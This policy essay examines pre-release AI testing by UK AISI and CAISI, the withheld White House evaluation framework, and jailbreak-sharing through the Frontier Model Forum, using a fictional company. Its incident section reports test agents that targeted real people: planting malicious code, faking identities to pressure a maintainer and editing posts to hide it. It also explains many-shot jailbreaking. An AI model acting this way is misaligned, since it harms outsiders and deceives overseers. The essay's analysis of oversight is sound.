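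Short tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A working jailbreak is a real flaw even if testers found it in one afternoon, but a week without finding any is weak evidence that none exist. Reports should at least give how many days the testers had and their computing budget, since those details would be of almost no use to an attacker.

### Access that companies and governments can take away

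*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph story that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had then reversed that decision.

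If the Telegraph was right, the problem lay more with Washington than with the companies. British officials had negotiated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a request from the US government, which wasn't party to them, was enough to interrupt the testing. The practical loss is hard to judge, because UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests for part of that period anyway.

CAISI officials recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Earlier in the year, the administration pushed out the center's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days, according to Axios. Merrow might be less candid with CAISI if it thought a political adviser could see its list of known weaknesses. The public also has less reason to trust a favourable result if the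 White House might have preferred it.

Even if the company doesn't interfere, the testers know they will need its cooperation again next year. A harsh report might lead it to offer a shorter testing period or a less useful version of its next model. Nobody has shown that either institute softened a finding for this reason, but agreements that let a company withdraw without consequences create a temptation to do so.

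Parliament could end this dependence by making testing compulsory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system but didn't rule out a law. UK AISI isn't asking for one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it wanted to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, not to mandate requirements for developers.

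A law could require companies to hand over the model, set a minimum testing period and punish refusal. It would have more trouble compelling what Anthropic found most useful, such as daily conversations between engineers and a frank list of weaknesses. A company that sees testers as inspectors will have its lawyers review what it sends them. Most of the developers Britain regulated would also be American, and they might respond by releasing models in Britain later. Still, a legal minimum wouldn't stop a company from offering more, and it would have given UK AISI a legal requirement to cite in September, in addition to a memorandum.

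### What testers can't tell anyone

Suppose the institute asks Merrow to let it fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), and Merrow refuses. If the agreement treats the negotiations as confidential, the testers can't reveal the refusal. The public sees a report with no fine-tuning results and can't tell whether the testers ran out of time, thought the test unnecessary or didn't get permission.

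In 2024 UK AISI listed what evaluators need, including a helpful-only model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning, and regular discussions with the company's technical staff. Anthropic's account of what it provided covers all of these except fine-tuning. Anthropic might have allowed fine-tuning without mentioning it, refused it, or never been asked for it. Fine-tuning matters because it can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't.

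UK AISI's habit of planning tests in advance suggests a partial solution. It could publish the headings of its plan without revealing the tests themselves, and mark which tests it didn't run, with a brief reason such as "no time" or "no access". Knowing that Merrow refused fine-tuning wouldn't help an attacker, so the company would struggle to call the information dangerous, although it would certainly find it embarrassing. The testers would need to secure the right to publish this, in writing, before they started, because a company that has just refused a test is unlikely to agree to publicise the refusal.

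Sometimes the testers can't share information with the company either. Government experts may know about a weapon or a criminal group from secret intelligence, and a test that draws on that intelligence could reveal it. In 2024 UK AISI was still developing its approach to telling developers about findings that might involve national security. If a CAISI test in a classified setting finds a flaw and the result is classified, Merrow could release the model without its engineers ever learning of the flaw.

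### The July 2026 incident and the pause in testing

An institute with unprotected models can also cause harm by running them. In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as its arrangements with them allow, and given the AI agents open internet access so they could download tools. The agents were supposed to break into the simulated network, but some targeted real people instead.

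UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough, because most of the actions belonged to one long episode and the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

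In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only vigilant individuals had stopped them.

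The institute puts much of the blame on its own setup. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to deceive people. Staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider it soon enough. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then stopped all the runs within an hour.

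Nondisclosure agreements are designed to prevent leaks, but no secret leaked in this case, and confidentiality could not address the danger of operating the model. Developers who hand over a model without its filters also rely on the institute to contain it, and here the containment failed and put outsiders at risk.

The institute did handle the disclosure well. It warned GitHub and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. In August it published its account, with a technical report, and named both models. Whatever the agreements restrict, they evidently allowed the institute to publish unflattering facts about the developers' products and about itself.

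It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had made the changes it promised and was resuming most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, helped. Staff must now justify each decision to give agents internet access. New monitoring tracks the tests as they run and can block an agent that exceeds its permitted limits. Test designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that each task has a legitimate solution.

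Tighter controls may make an agent look less dangerous than it would be in criminal hands, because it has fewer tools during testing. The institute had given agents internet access because real attackers have it, and it hopes to keep its tests realistic by using fine-grained controls rather than cutting agents off completely.

Later in October, UK AISI (2026) published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Few findings under these agreements get two public investigations. Each side has an interest in the answer, because the more of the behavior the institute's test setup explains, the less can be blamed on Anthropic's model. The institute also planned a review by METR, the independent evaluator, which had neither built the model nor run the test.

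## Deciding who sees a government institute's test results

In early August 2026, UK AISI publicly reported that AI agents in its own tests had targeted real people, and named the two models involved. That same week, the White House showed a group of AI companies its new rules for reviewing American models before release, but did not publish them. The newsletter *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) covers both events.

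### Who might read a test report

In CAISI's fictional report on Merrow, the chatbot's filters failed in 12 of 30 attempts. With the filters off, the model broke into five of eight simulated networks. CAISI could send the report to Merrow alone or share it with progressively larger groups of readers.

| Reader | What they could do with the report | What they need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Merrow | Repair the filters | Everything, including the working prompts |
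| Other US agencies | Protect their own networks, catch the testers' errors | The hacking result and the technique |
| Allied institutes, such as UK AISI | Repeat the tests | The methods, and ideally the prompts |
| Legislators | Question Merrow and CAISI, decide whether the law needs changing | The failure rate, the dates, what Merrow did |
| Other AI companies | Look for the same weakness in their own models | The technique, without Merrow's trade secrets |
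| Researchers | Dispute the scoring, design better filters | The methods, and for some work the prompts |
| The public | Decide whether to use the chatbot | The failure rate and whether Merrow fixed the flaw |

The need for dangerous detail doesn't shrink steadily down this list. A rival company needs the technique, while a senator could make good use of a few dates. If Merrow released the chatbot eight days after CAISI reported the flaw and repaired it three weeks later, the senator could question both the release and the delay. An attacker who read the same dates after the repair would gain almost nothing. An institute that writes one full report and trims it for each wider audience may therefore cut the wrong things. It should choose what to include based on what each reader has to decide.

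Sharing results more widely also helps catch the institute's own mistakes. Merrow will point out a mistake that makes its model look dangerous, but has little reason to mention one that makes it look safe. Other agencies might catch either kind, though they work for the same administration as CAISI. Outside researchers and rival companies are most likely to object that a report is too favorable.

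### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited one from September 2025 that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and another from May 2026 that assessed a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Budd was responding to reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test results altogether. He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's public comparisons helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a large role for the NSA in testing, and asked that CAISI keep working with it and publish as much as possible.

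Budd's examples weaken the case for a complete halt. He described the DeepSeek models as open source, so CAISI presumably owed DeepSeek no confidentiality. An official could argue that reporting how well a free model hacks advertises it to criminals. That is a reason to leave out some results, but businesses still need to know if a model they might install has serious security flaws.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By November the center, now called CAISSI, still wasn't publishing and had no permanent leader. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, so it would probably publish less than UK AISI even if it were free to publish. The White House didn't answer the reporter's specific questions about the center.

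Some think the center's informal reporting line to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. As long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether that is happening.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison works for some results, such as failure rates, which are a bit like crash ratings because they help buyers choose and put pressure on manufacturers. But unlike crash data, which doesn't help anyone cause a crash, a detailed account of how testers beat a filter would help an attacker beat it.

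### The classified hacking benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before the report about CAISI. The order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities, and calls those above a certain threshold "covered frontier models". The text published by the White House sets up a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well models can hack, and use it to set the threshold.
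2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to anyone else. Terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public does.

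The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. An unsigned draft had set the review period at 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult several bodies, including NIST.

The order mentions only developers and researchers as readers of the results outside the government, and agencies share assessments with them "as appropriate". It doesn't provide for reports to Congress, allied institutes or the public. Budd took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides what is appropriate. The text clearly lets the director decide which models count, but it's less clear whether the director also decides what to share.

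The order doesn't explain why the benchmark has to be secret, but there are good reasons. If the government published the hacking tasks, they could end up in the data that companies use to train models, and high scores would then mean little. A foreign government could also see which abilities American officials had failed to test.

The threshold is a harder case. Developers need to know it to plan, but they could also use it to train a model to finish just below it. Companies wanted to know early whether the rules would apply to models they were still building, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but told PBS he was concerned that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

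Suppose Merrow's next model scores above the threshold. Officials can tell Merrow so, but an engineer without a clearance can't see the tasks, and so can't show that the testers scored them wrongly. People inside the government would then have to catch any errors. CAISI's first judgement of the ChatGPT Agent flaws was wrong, so Merrow would have reason to want a second opinion.

### A framework that the order left unclassified

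The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, the rules that companies follow when they submit a model. Policymakers and other observers therefore expected to read the framework. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied that the administration didn't intend to share every unclassified document with the whole world.

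On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies. The guests included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself.

What the public knows about the contents comes mostly from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

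- The rules cover closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but don't clearly define either phrase.
- Open models are exempt, and the framework explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release.
- During the review, "employees" have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
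- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

Some of these points are hard to assess without the text. Nolan took the limit on employees to mean the company's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict companies from using powerful models internally before anyone outside has checked them, which many earlier proposals did not address. If the limit only covers which government employees can log in, it does much less.

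If a government institute asks for nearly finished models, its testers see something close to what customers will get, but a developer that has already set a launch date will be reluctant to redesign its safeguards.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. Nolan pointed out that this exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have made DeepSeek hand over a model early, though CAISI could still test DeepSeek's models after release, as it did before June.

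### The lawsuit over the rules

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed records requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department. It asked for the framework's text and legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days.

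Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group's lawyers asked the court to make the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. They argued that a later victory would come too late because California legislators were voting on AI standards, investors were committing money, and new models were passing through a review whose rules outsiders could not examine.

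The Office of Science and Technology Policy quickly released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) posted pictures of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government, and The Information reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month. On 30 October, the cyber director's office answered for all the defendants. It had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the government's list:

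| Record | Pages | Why the government withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, CISA 2015, privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, CISA 2015, confidential business information |

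The national security exemption covers only information that an official has properly classified. In August, a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a records request, or the official may have been wrong. The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the test for Top Secret. If the framework is classified, company staff who discussed it in August would now need clearances to read it.

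The other grounds for withholding the framework also look doubtful. CISA 2015 protects threat information that people share with the government, and rules that officials wrote themselves don't seem to fit that description. Courts generally don't let an agency withhold a policy it has already adopted as part of its internal deliberations, although a separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents.

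The government has a stronger case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists. A public list would also show foreign spies which companies hold an unreleased model that is good at hacking.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November. At the start of December, the public had the framework's title, date and length, and what attendees had told reporters.

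### Who gains from keeping the rules private

The administration has said little in defence of keeping the framework private. When Trump signed the order, the White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. One could argue from this that, because the scheme depends on companies volunteering, they may be franker about security weaknesses if the terms stay private. The framework also covers how to guard unreleased models, and publishing that part could help thieves.

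That argument supports hiding some of the seven pages. On 9 September, 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent the president a letter. The groups included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but they wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public.

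The groups' best argument was that voters can't judge how officials use their power over AI models unless they know the rules. The government would see the most capable models first and might be able to deny or restrict public access to them. Congress is considering laws on the same models, and the groups argued that its members need the full framework to write them.

Small companies have a more practical complaint. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large firms. Suppose Merrow is a small company left out of the White House conversations. A hospital asks whether the government has reviewed Merrow's chatbot, because a bigger rival's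 product has been reviewed. Merrow doesn't know whether its model qualifies or what a review would involve.

The exemption might help makers of open models, because they face fewer obstacles than the leaders they are trying to catch. But some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies can't tell whether the exemption is an advantage without reading the framework.

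Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the coalition's letter, objected that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. He thought it could be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and thought secret, voluntary rules were a bad way to govern such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants to put a civilian agency in charge, with decisions that people can see and question.

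Favouritism may be the most serious risk. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against each other and of retaliating against AI companies. If officials gave one developer a two-day review and its rival the full 30 days, the rival couldn't point to a published rule that the officials had broken. Even people who trust the current officials have reason to object, since their successors would inherit the same discretion.

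American secrecy about testing predates June. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency either. But CAISI could at least publish reports under those agreements, and some joint results with the British came out.

### Britain's continued reports

UK AISI works with many of the same secrets as the American government, including unreleased American models with their filters off, but it still published its description of the July incident. GitHub, which hosted the fake accounts, confirmed that the activity had broken its terms of service, so readers didn't have to rely entirely on the institute.

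The British approach also has gaps, including unnamed models and undisclosed publication terms. But UK AISI's record is good evidence that a government can tell the public about failures in American companies' models and still keep access to them. The access troubles of September and October don't clearly count against this, since nobody has shown that UK AISI's publications caused them.

### What a public summary could contain

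CAISI could publish a one-page summary of the Merrow test without helping attackers much. In this version, only the people who need the full report have it, and CAISI publishes the summary after Merrow has repaired the filters. The details are again fictional.

| Line in the summary | What the public reads | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Version 4, tested from 2 to 20 March | Nothing |
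| Access | Filters on and off; Merrow refused fine-tuning | How the filters work |
| Safeguards | Failed in 12 of 30 attempts, and in 3 of 30 after the repair | The technique and the prompts |
| Hacking ability | Above the government's threshold | The threshold, the tasks and the score |
| Response | Merrow repaired the filters 29 days after CAISI's report | The design of the repair |
| Full report | 31 people at Merrow, UK AISI and three US agencies have it | Their names |
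| Next review | CAISI will reconsider what to release on 1 September | Nothing |

The safeguards line is the main reason to wait. If CAISI published a failure rate of 40% before the repair, attackers would learn that the chatbot was worth their time. CAISI would need a deadline after which it published the line even if Merrow hadn't repaired the flaw. Otherwise, a company could keep a bad result secret by leaving the flaw in place.

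The line on hacking ability reveals the least, because companies already publish this kind of information. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Saying only that a model is "above the threshold" is much vaguer, though officials would have to decide whether a developer could combine several such announcements to work out roughly where the threshold lies.

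The White House could publish most of the framework on the same principle. Companies need to know how to apply, who decides, how long the government keeps a model and how to dispute a decision, none of which helps anyone hack. Officials could black out the threshold, the storage arrangements and the partners' names. If the seven-page framework is still too sensitive to publish, they could write a public version, as developers are already expected to do with their own documents under SB 53.

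A yearly tally would also help, like the count the Corson panel wanted the government to keep of its restrictions on university research. Officials could report how many models companies submitted, how many counted as covered, how long reviews took, how many trusted partners there were and how often the government asked for a delay. With only three or four companies taking part, rivals might guess whose models the numbers described, which would be a commercial annoyance but hardly a security problem.

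A summary can still mislead if its writer picks the flattering numbers. CAISI could reduce that risk by giving the full report to a congressional committee, whose cleared staff could compare it with the summary and object publicly if the summary was unfair. The committee would need the results, the dates and the list of tests that CAISI had planned but not run, but it wouldn't need Merrow's prompts.

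## Sharing threats and flaws between competing AI companies

CAISI can warn other developers about a flaw in Merrow's chatbot only if it knows about the flaw. Merrow could warn them directly. Its competitors are the companies most likely to have the same flaw, because they build similar models and protect them with similar filters. But they would also gain customers if Merrow's chatbot got a bad reputation, so Merrow has reason to keep quiet.

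The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the main attempt to get AI companies to warn each other anyway.

### What the companies agreed to

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share safety information. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers then spent a year working out what the companies could tell each other. The resulting agreement is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are specific to frontier AI, so a bug in a company's billing system wouldn't count.

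The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients to nine uses of what they learn. The right-hand column below applies each one to a jailbreak that Merrow has shared with a fictional rival, Calder.

| Permitted use | What Calder could do with Merrow's jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people using it |
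| Safe development of models | Generate training examples that teach its own model to resist it |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses it on Calder's service |
| Model evaluations | Add it to the attacks Calder tries before each release |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters |
| Safety research | Study why the technique works |
| Safety guidance development | Change its internal safety rules |
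| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag conversations that look like the attack |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same weakness in its own systems |

All nine uses serve safety or security, so Calder couldn't put Merrow's failure rate in a sales pitch. This limit is harder to enforce for capabilities of concern. If Merrow tells Calder that a new training method made its model much better at hacking, Calder's researchers will still know that the method works when they develop their own models.

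The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same six were members in August 2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which noted that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belonged.

### What the first-year update reports

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the agreement's first year. It reports that members shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, from "jailbreak repositories" to better safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are questions that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask.

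A repository of working jailbreaks is one of the most dangerous things an AI company can give a rival. If the members really exchanged such repositories, they must trust the channel a good deal.

The update leaves out almost everything an outsider would need to judge it. The Forum hasn't published the agreement. It didn't say how many flaws members shared, how many came from each company, or how long repairs took. It also didn't explain what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information, or mention any outside check. In May the Forum called the results promising and referred to concrete security improvements across member firms, but described none of them.

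The Forum could safely publish a yearly tally, like the one suggested for the White House's reviews. It would show whether the agreement was working, and might also show that one member had shared nothing.

Regulators don't necessarily see the exchanges either. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. It advises against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies would then limit what they share. That argument is good when applied to near misses and early warnings, which companies might never write down if each one went to a regulator, but weaker when a flaw has already hurt someone. A law such as SB 53 applies to a serious incident whether or not the company has told its rivals.

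### Following one flaw to a rival's repair

The Forum has described only the first half of a real case. Before the agreement, it tested briefings on material its members were publishing, including several jailbreaks found by Anthropic, and helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The Forum didn't name the jailbreaks, but Anthropic had already published one, many-shot jailbreaking, in April 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges, sometimes hundreds, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and then asks a real harmful question. The model tends to continue the pattern. The technique also worked on other companies' models, and Anthropic briefed other developers about it. In one test, Anthropic's countermeasure cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The Forum's accounts don't describe what any rival did with a warning like this.

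The second half has to be imagined. Suppose Merrow and Calder are both members, and Merrow's own staff find the flaw that CAISI found in the earlier example. The transfer might go like this:

1. On day 1, Merrow's testers write up the technique and collect 30 prompts that use it. A lawyer checks that the write-up fits one of the three categories and removes a mention of Merrow's next launch date.
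2. On day 2, Merrow deletes the description of how its own filters work and sends the rest to a named contact at Calder.
3. On day 3, Calder's testers try the 30 prompts on their own chatbot. Only two work, because Merrow's staff had tuned the prompts to Merrow's model.
4. On day 5, the testers rewrite the prompts using the same technique, and 11 of the 30 work.
5. On day 9, Calder changes its filter. One of the 30 still works, and the new filter also blocks some harmless questions from network engineers.
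6. On day 12, Calder loosens the filter slightly and tells Merrow which version it kept. Merrow hadn't thought to check for harmless questions, and finds that its own repair has the same fault.

Calder would have been wrong to stop on day 3, when the flaw seemed not to affect it. The description of the technique mattered more than the prompts, because if Merrow had sent only the prompts, Calder would have blocked two of them and left its chatbot open to the rest.

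Calder's testers are unusually good reviewers of Merrow's work because they know the field, have their own model to try the attack on, and have no reason to flatter Merrow. They repeated the work, built on it and caught an error. They could do all this without publishing anything, but then nobody outside the two companies would know the flaw had existed.

The Forum hasn't said whether a recipient has to test its own model, fix any flaws it finds or report back, so Calder could have filed the message and done nothing more.

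### Using the Forum against model copying

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is adversarial when someone does it on a large scale against the provider's terms, usually through accounts that hide who is asking.

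Copying a model is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its protections. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that criminals can use an openly released copy without worrying that a filter will stop them.

Companies can detect these campaigns better together. One company may see 300 accounts asking similar questions at the same times, which could be a busy customer. If a rival sees the same payment details and network addresses behind another 300 accounts, that explanation becomes much less likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company traced several campaigns to particular laboratories, in some cases with help from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000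 exchanges to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found accounts that shared payment methods and coordinated their timing.

The companies can share much of this without revealing what anyone typed. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested exchanging hashed prompts along with details about accounts and their behaviour, according to Just Security. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text. If two companies compute the same code, they have almost certainly received the same prompt. Changing one word of a prompt changes its code, so this method can't match reworded prompts.

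Meserole testified that, because of antitrust law, member companies had been cautious even in discussing how to identify copying and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Countering it might mean that competitors agree to cut off the same customers or to delay a release, and such agreements risk breaking the law.

The copying has continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract the private reasoning of the company's models. If OpenAI's rivals first heard about the method from that post, they went nearly three months without a warning. They may well have heard earlier through the Forum, but the public can't tell.

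It makes sense that three competitors chose to work together on this problem, because copying costs all of them money and reporting an attack by a foreign rival doesn't embarrass the company that reports it. A company that reports a jailbreak, however, admits that its own product failed.

### Why companies hold back

AI companies have an incentive to stay silent about threats and flaws. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) explained this incentive with a model of two firms that each spend money on security and can share what they learn. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm does better still if it takes the other's information and keeps its own to itself, so sharing breaks down without some extra incentive.

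Suppose two competing companies, Merrow and Calder, each need $6 million worth of testing to make their chatbots acceptably safe. If one shares its findings, half of what it spends on testing also counts towards the other's $6 million.

If neither company shares, each spends $6 million. If both share, each can spend $4 million, because its own testing plus half of the other's adds up to $6 million. Sharing also costs each company $0.5 million for lawyers, secure systems and staff to write up findings, for a total of $4.5 million.

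If only Merrow shares, it gets nothing back and spends the full $6 million plus the $0.5 million. Calder gets $3 million worth of testing free and pays for only the other $3 million.

| | Calder shares | Calder keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Merrow shares** | Merrow pays 4.5, Calder pays 4.5 | Merrow pays 6.5, Calder pays 3 |
| **Merrow keeps quiet** | Merrow pays 3, Calder pays 6.5 | Merrow pays 6, Calder pays 6 |

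Calder pays less by keeping quiet, whatever Merrow does. It pays $3 million instead of $4.5 million if Merrow shares, and $6 million instead of $6.5 million if Merrow doesn't. The same is true for Merrow, so both keep quiet and pay $6 million each, although each would pay only $4.5 million if both shared.

The companies deal with each other year after year, which gives them more reason to share. If Calder keeps quiet and Merrow responds by no longer sharing with it from the next year on, Calder saves $1.5 million once and then pays an extra $1.5 million every year. Few companies would accept that unless they expected the arrangement to end soon.

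The threat works only if Merrow notices. A company that receives no warnings from Calder can't tell whether Calder found nothing or found a flaw and hid it, unless the two also test each other's models. This is a good argument for a tally of the flaws each company reports, which the Forum hasn't published. Even a tally seen only by members would show if a company with hundreds of safety staff had reported two flaws in a year while the others averaged 15.

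The example leaves out how Merrow could benefit from Calder's troubles. If a scandal at Calder would send customers to Merrow, warning Calder costs Merrow far more than $0.5 million. But a catastrophe at one company could lead to strict laws for all of them, which makes a rival's safety more valuable to Merrow. According to the Forum's brief, sharing loses its value quickly when members fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators.

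### What happened in cybersecurity

Companies have faced the same problem with ordinary hacking for almost three decades. In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged each critical industry to set up a centre for sharing information about attacks. The banks opened theirs in 1999, and many other industries followed. These centres are called information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs.

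People usually cite the banks' information-sharing centre as the model. Its members can submit reports anonymously, which makes reporting much less embarrassing. Banks used it to exchange technical details of the attacks that flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013. They had good reason to help each other, because customers who can't reach one bank's website may start to worry about other banks. AI companies have a similar but weaker reason to help each other.

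Security teams also needed a simple way to tell each other how widely a warning could be shared. British officials created the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, now maintains it. The sender puts one of five labels on a message. The right-hand column shows how Merrow might use the labels.

| Label | Who may receive the message | What Merrow might mark this way |
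|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the sender gave it to | The 30 working prompts |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The technique, before repair |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Signs that someone is using the attack |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | The technique, after repair |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The failure rate, after repair |

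The labels are much easier to use than the CUI markings because nobody has to find an applicable law or category first. They are also weaker, because the protocol is only a convention among people who want to keep receiving warnings. A recipient who ignores a label usually loses the others' trust but doesn't get sued. A contract can add penalties, and the Forum's members may have signed one that does.

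A security company with 200 clients can pass an AMBER warning on to them without much risk, but a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of customers. Merrow should therefore use AMBER+STRICT for anything an attacker could use directly.

The government's own effort went less well. Under CISA 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (also called CISA) ran a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passed technical signs of attacks between computers. *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), an audit by the department's inspector general, reports that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%.

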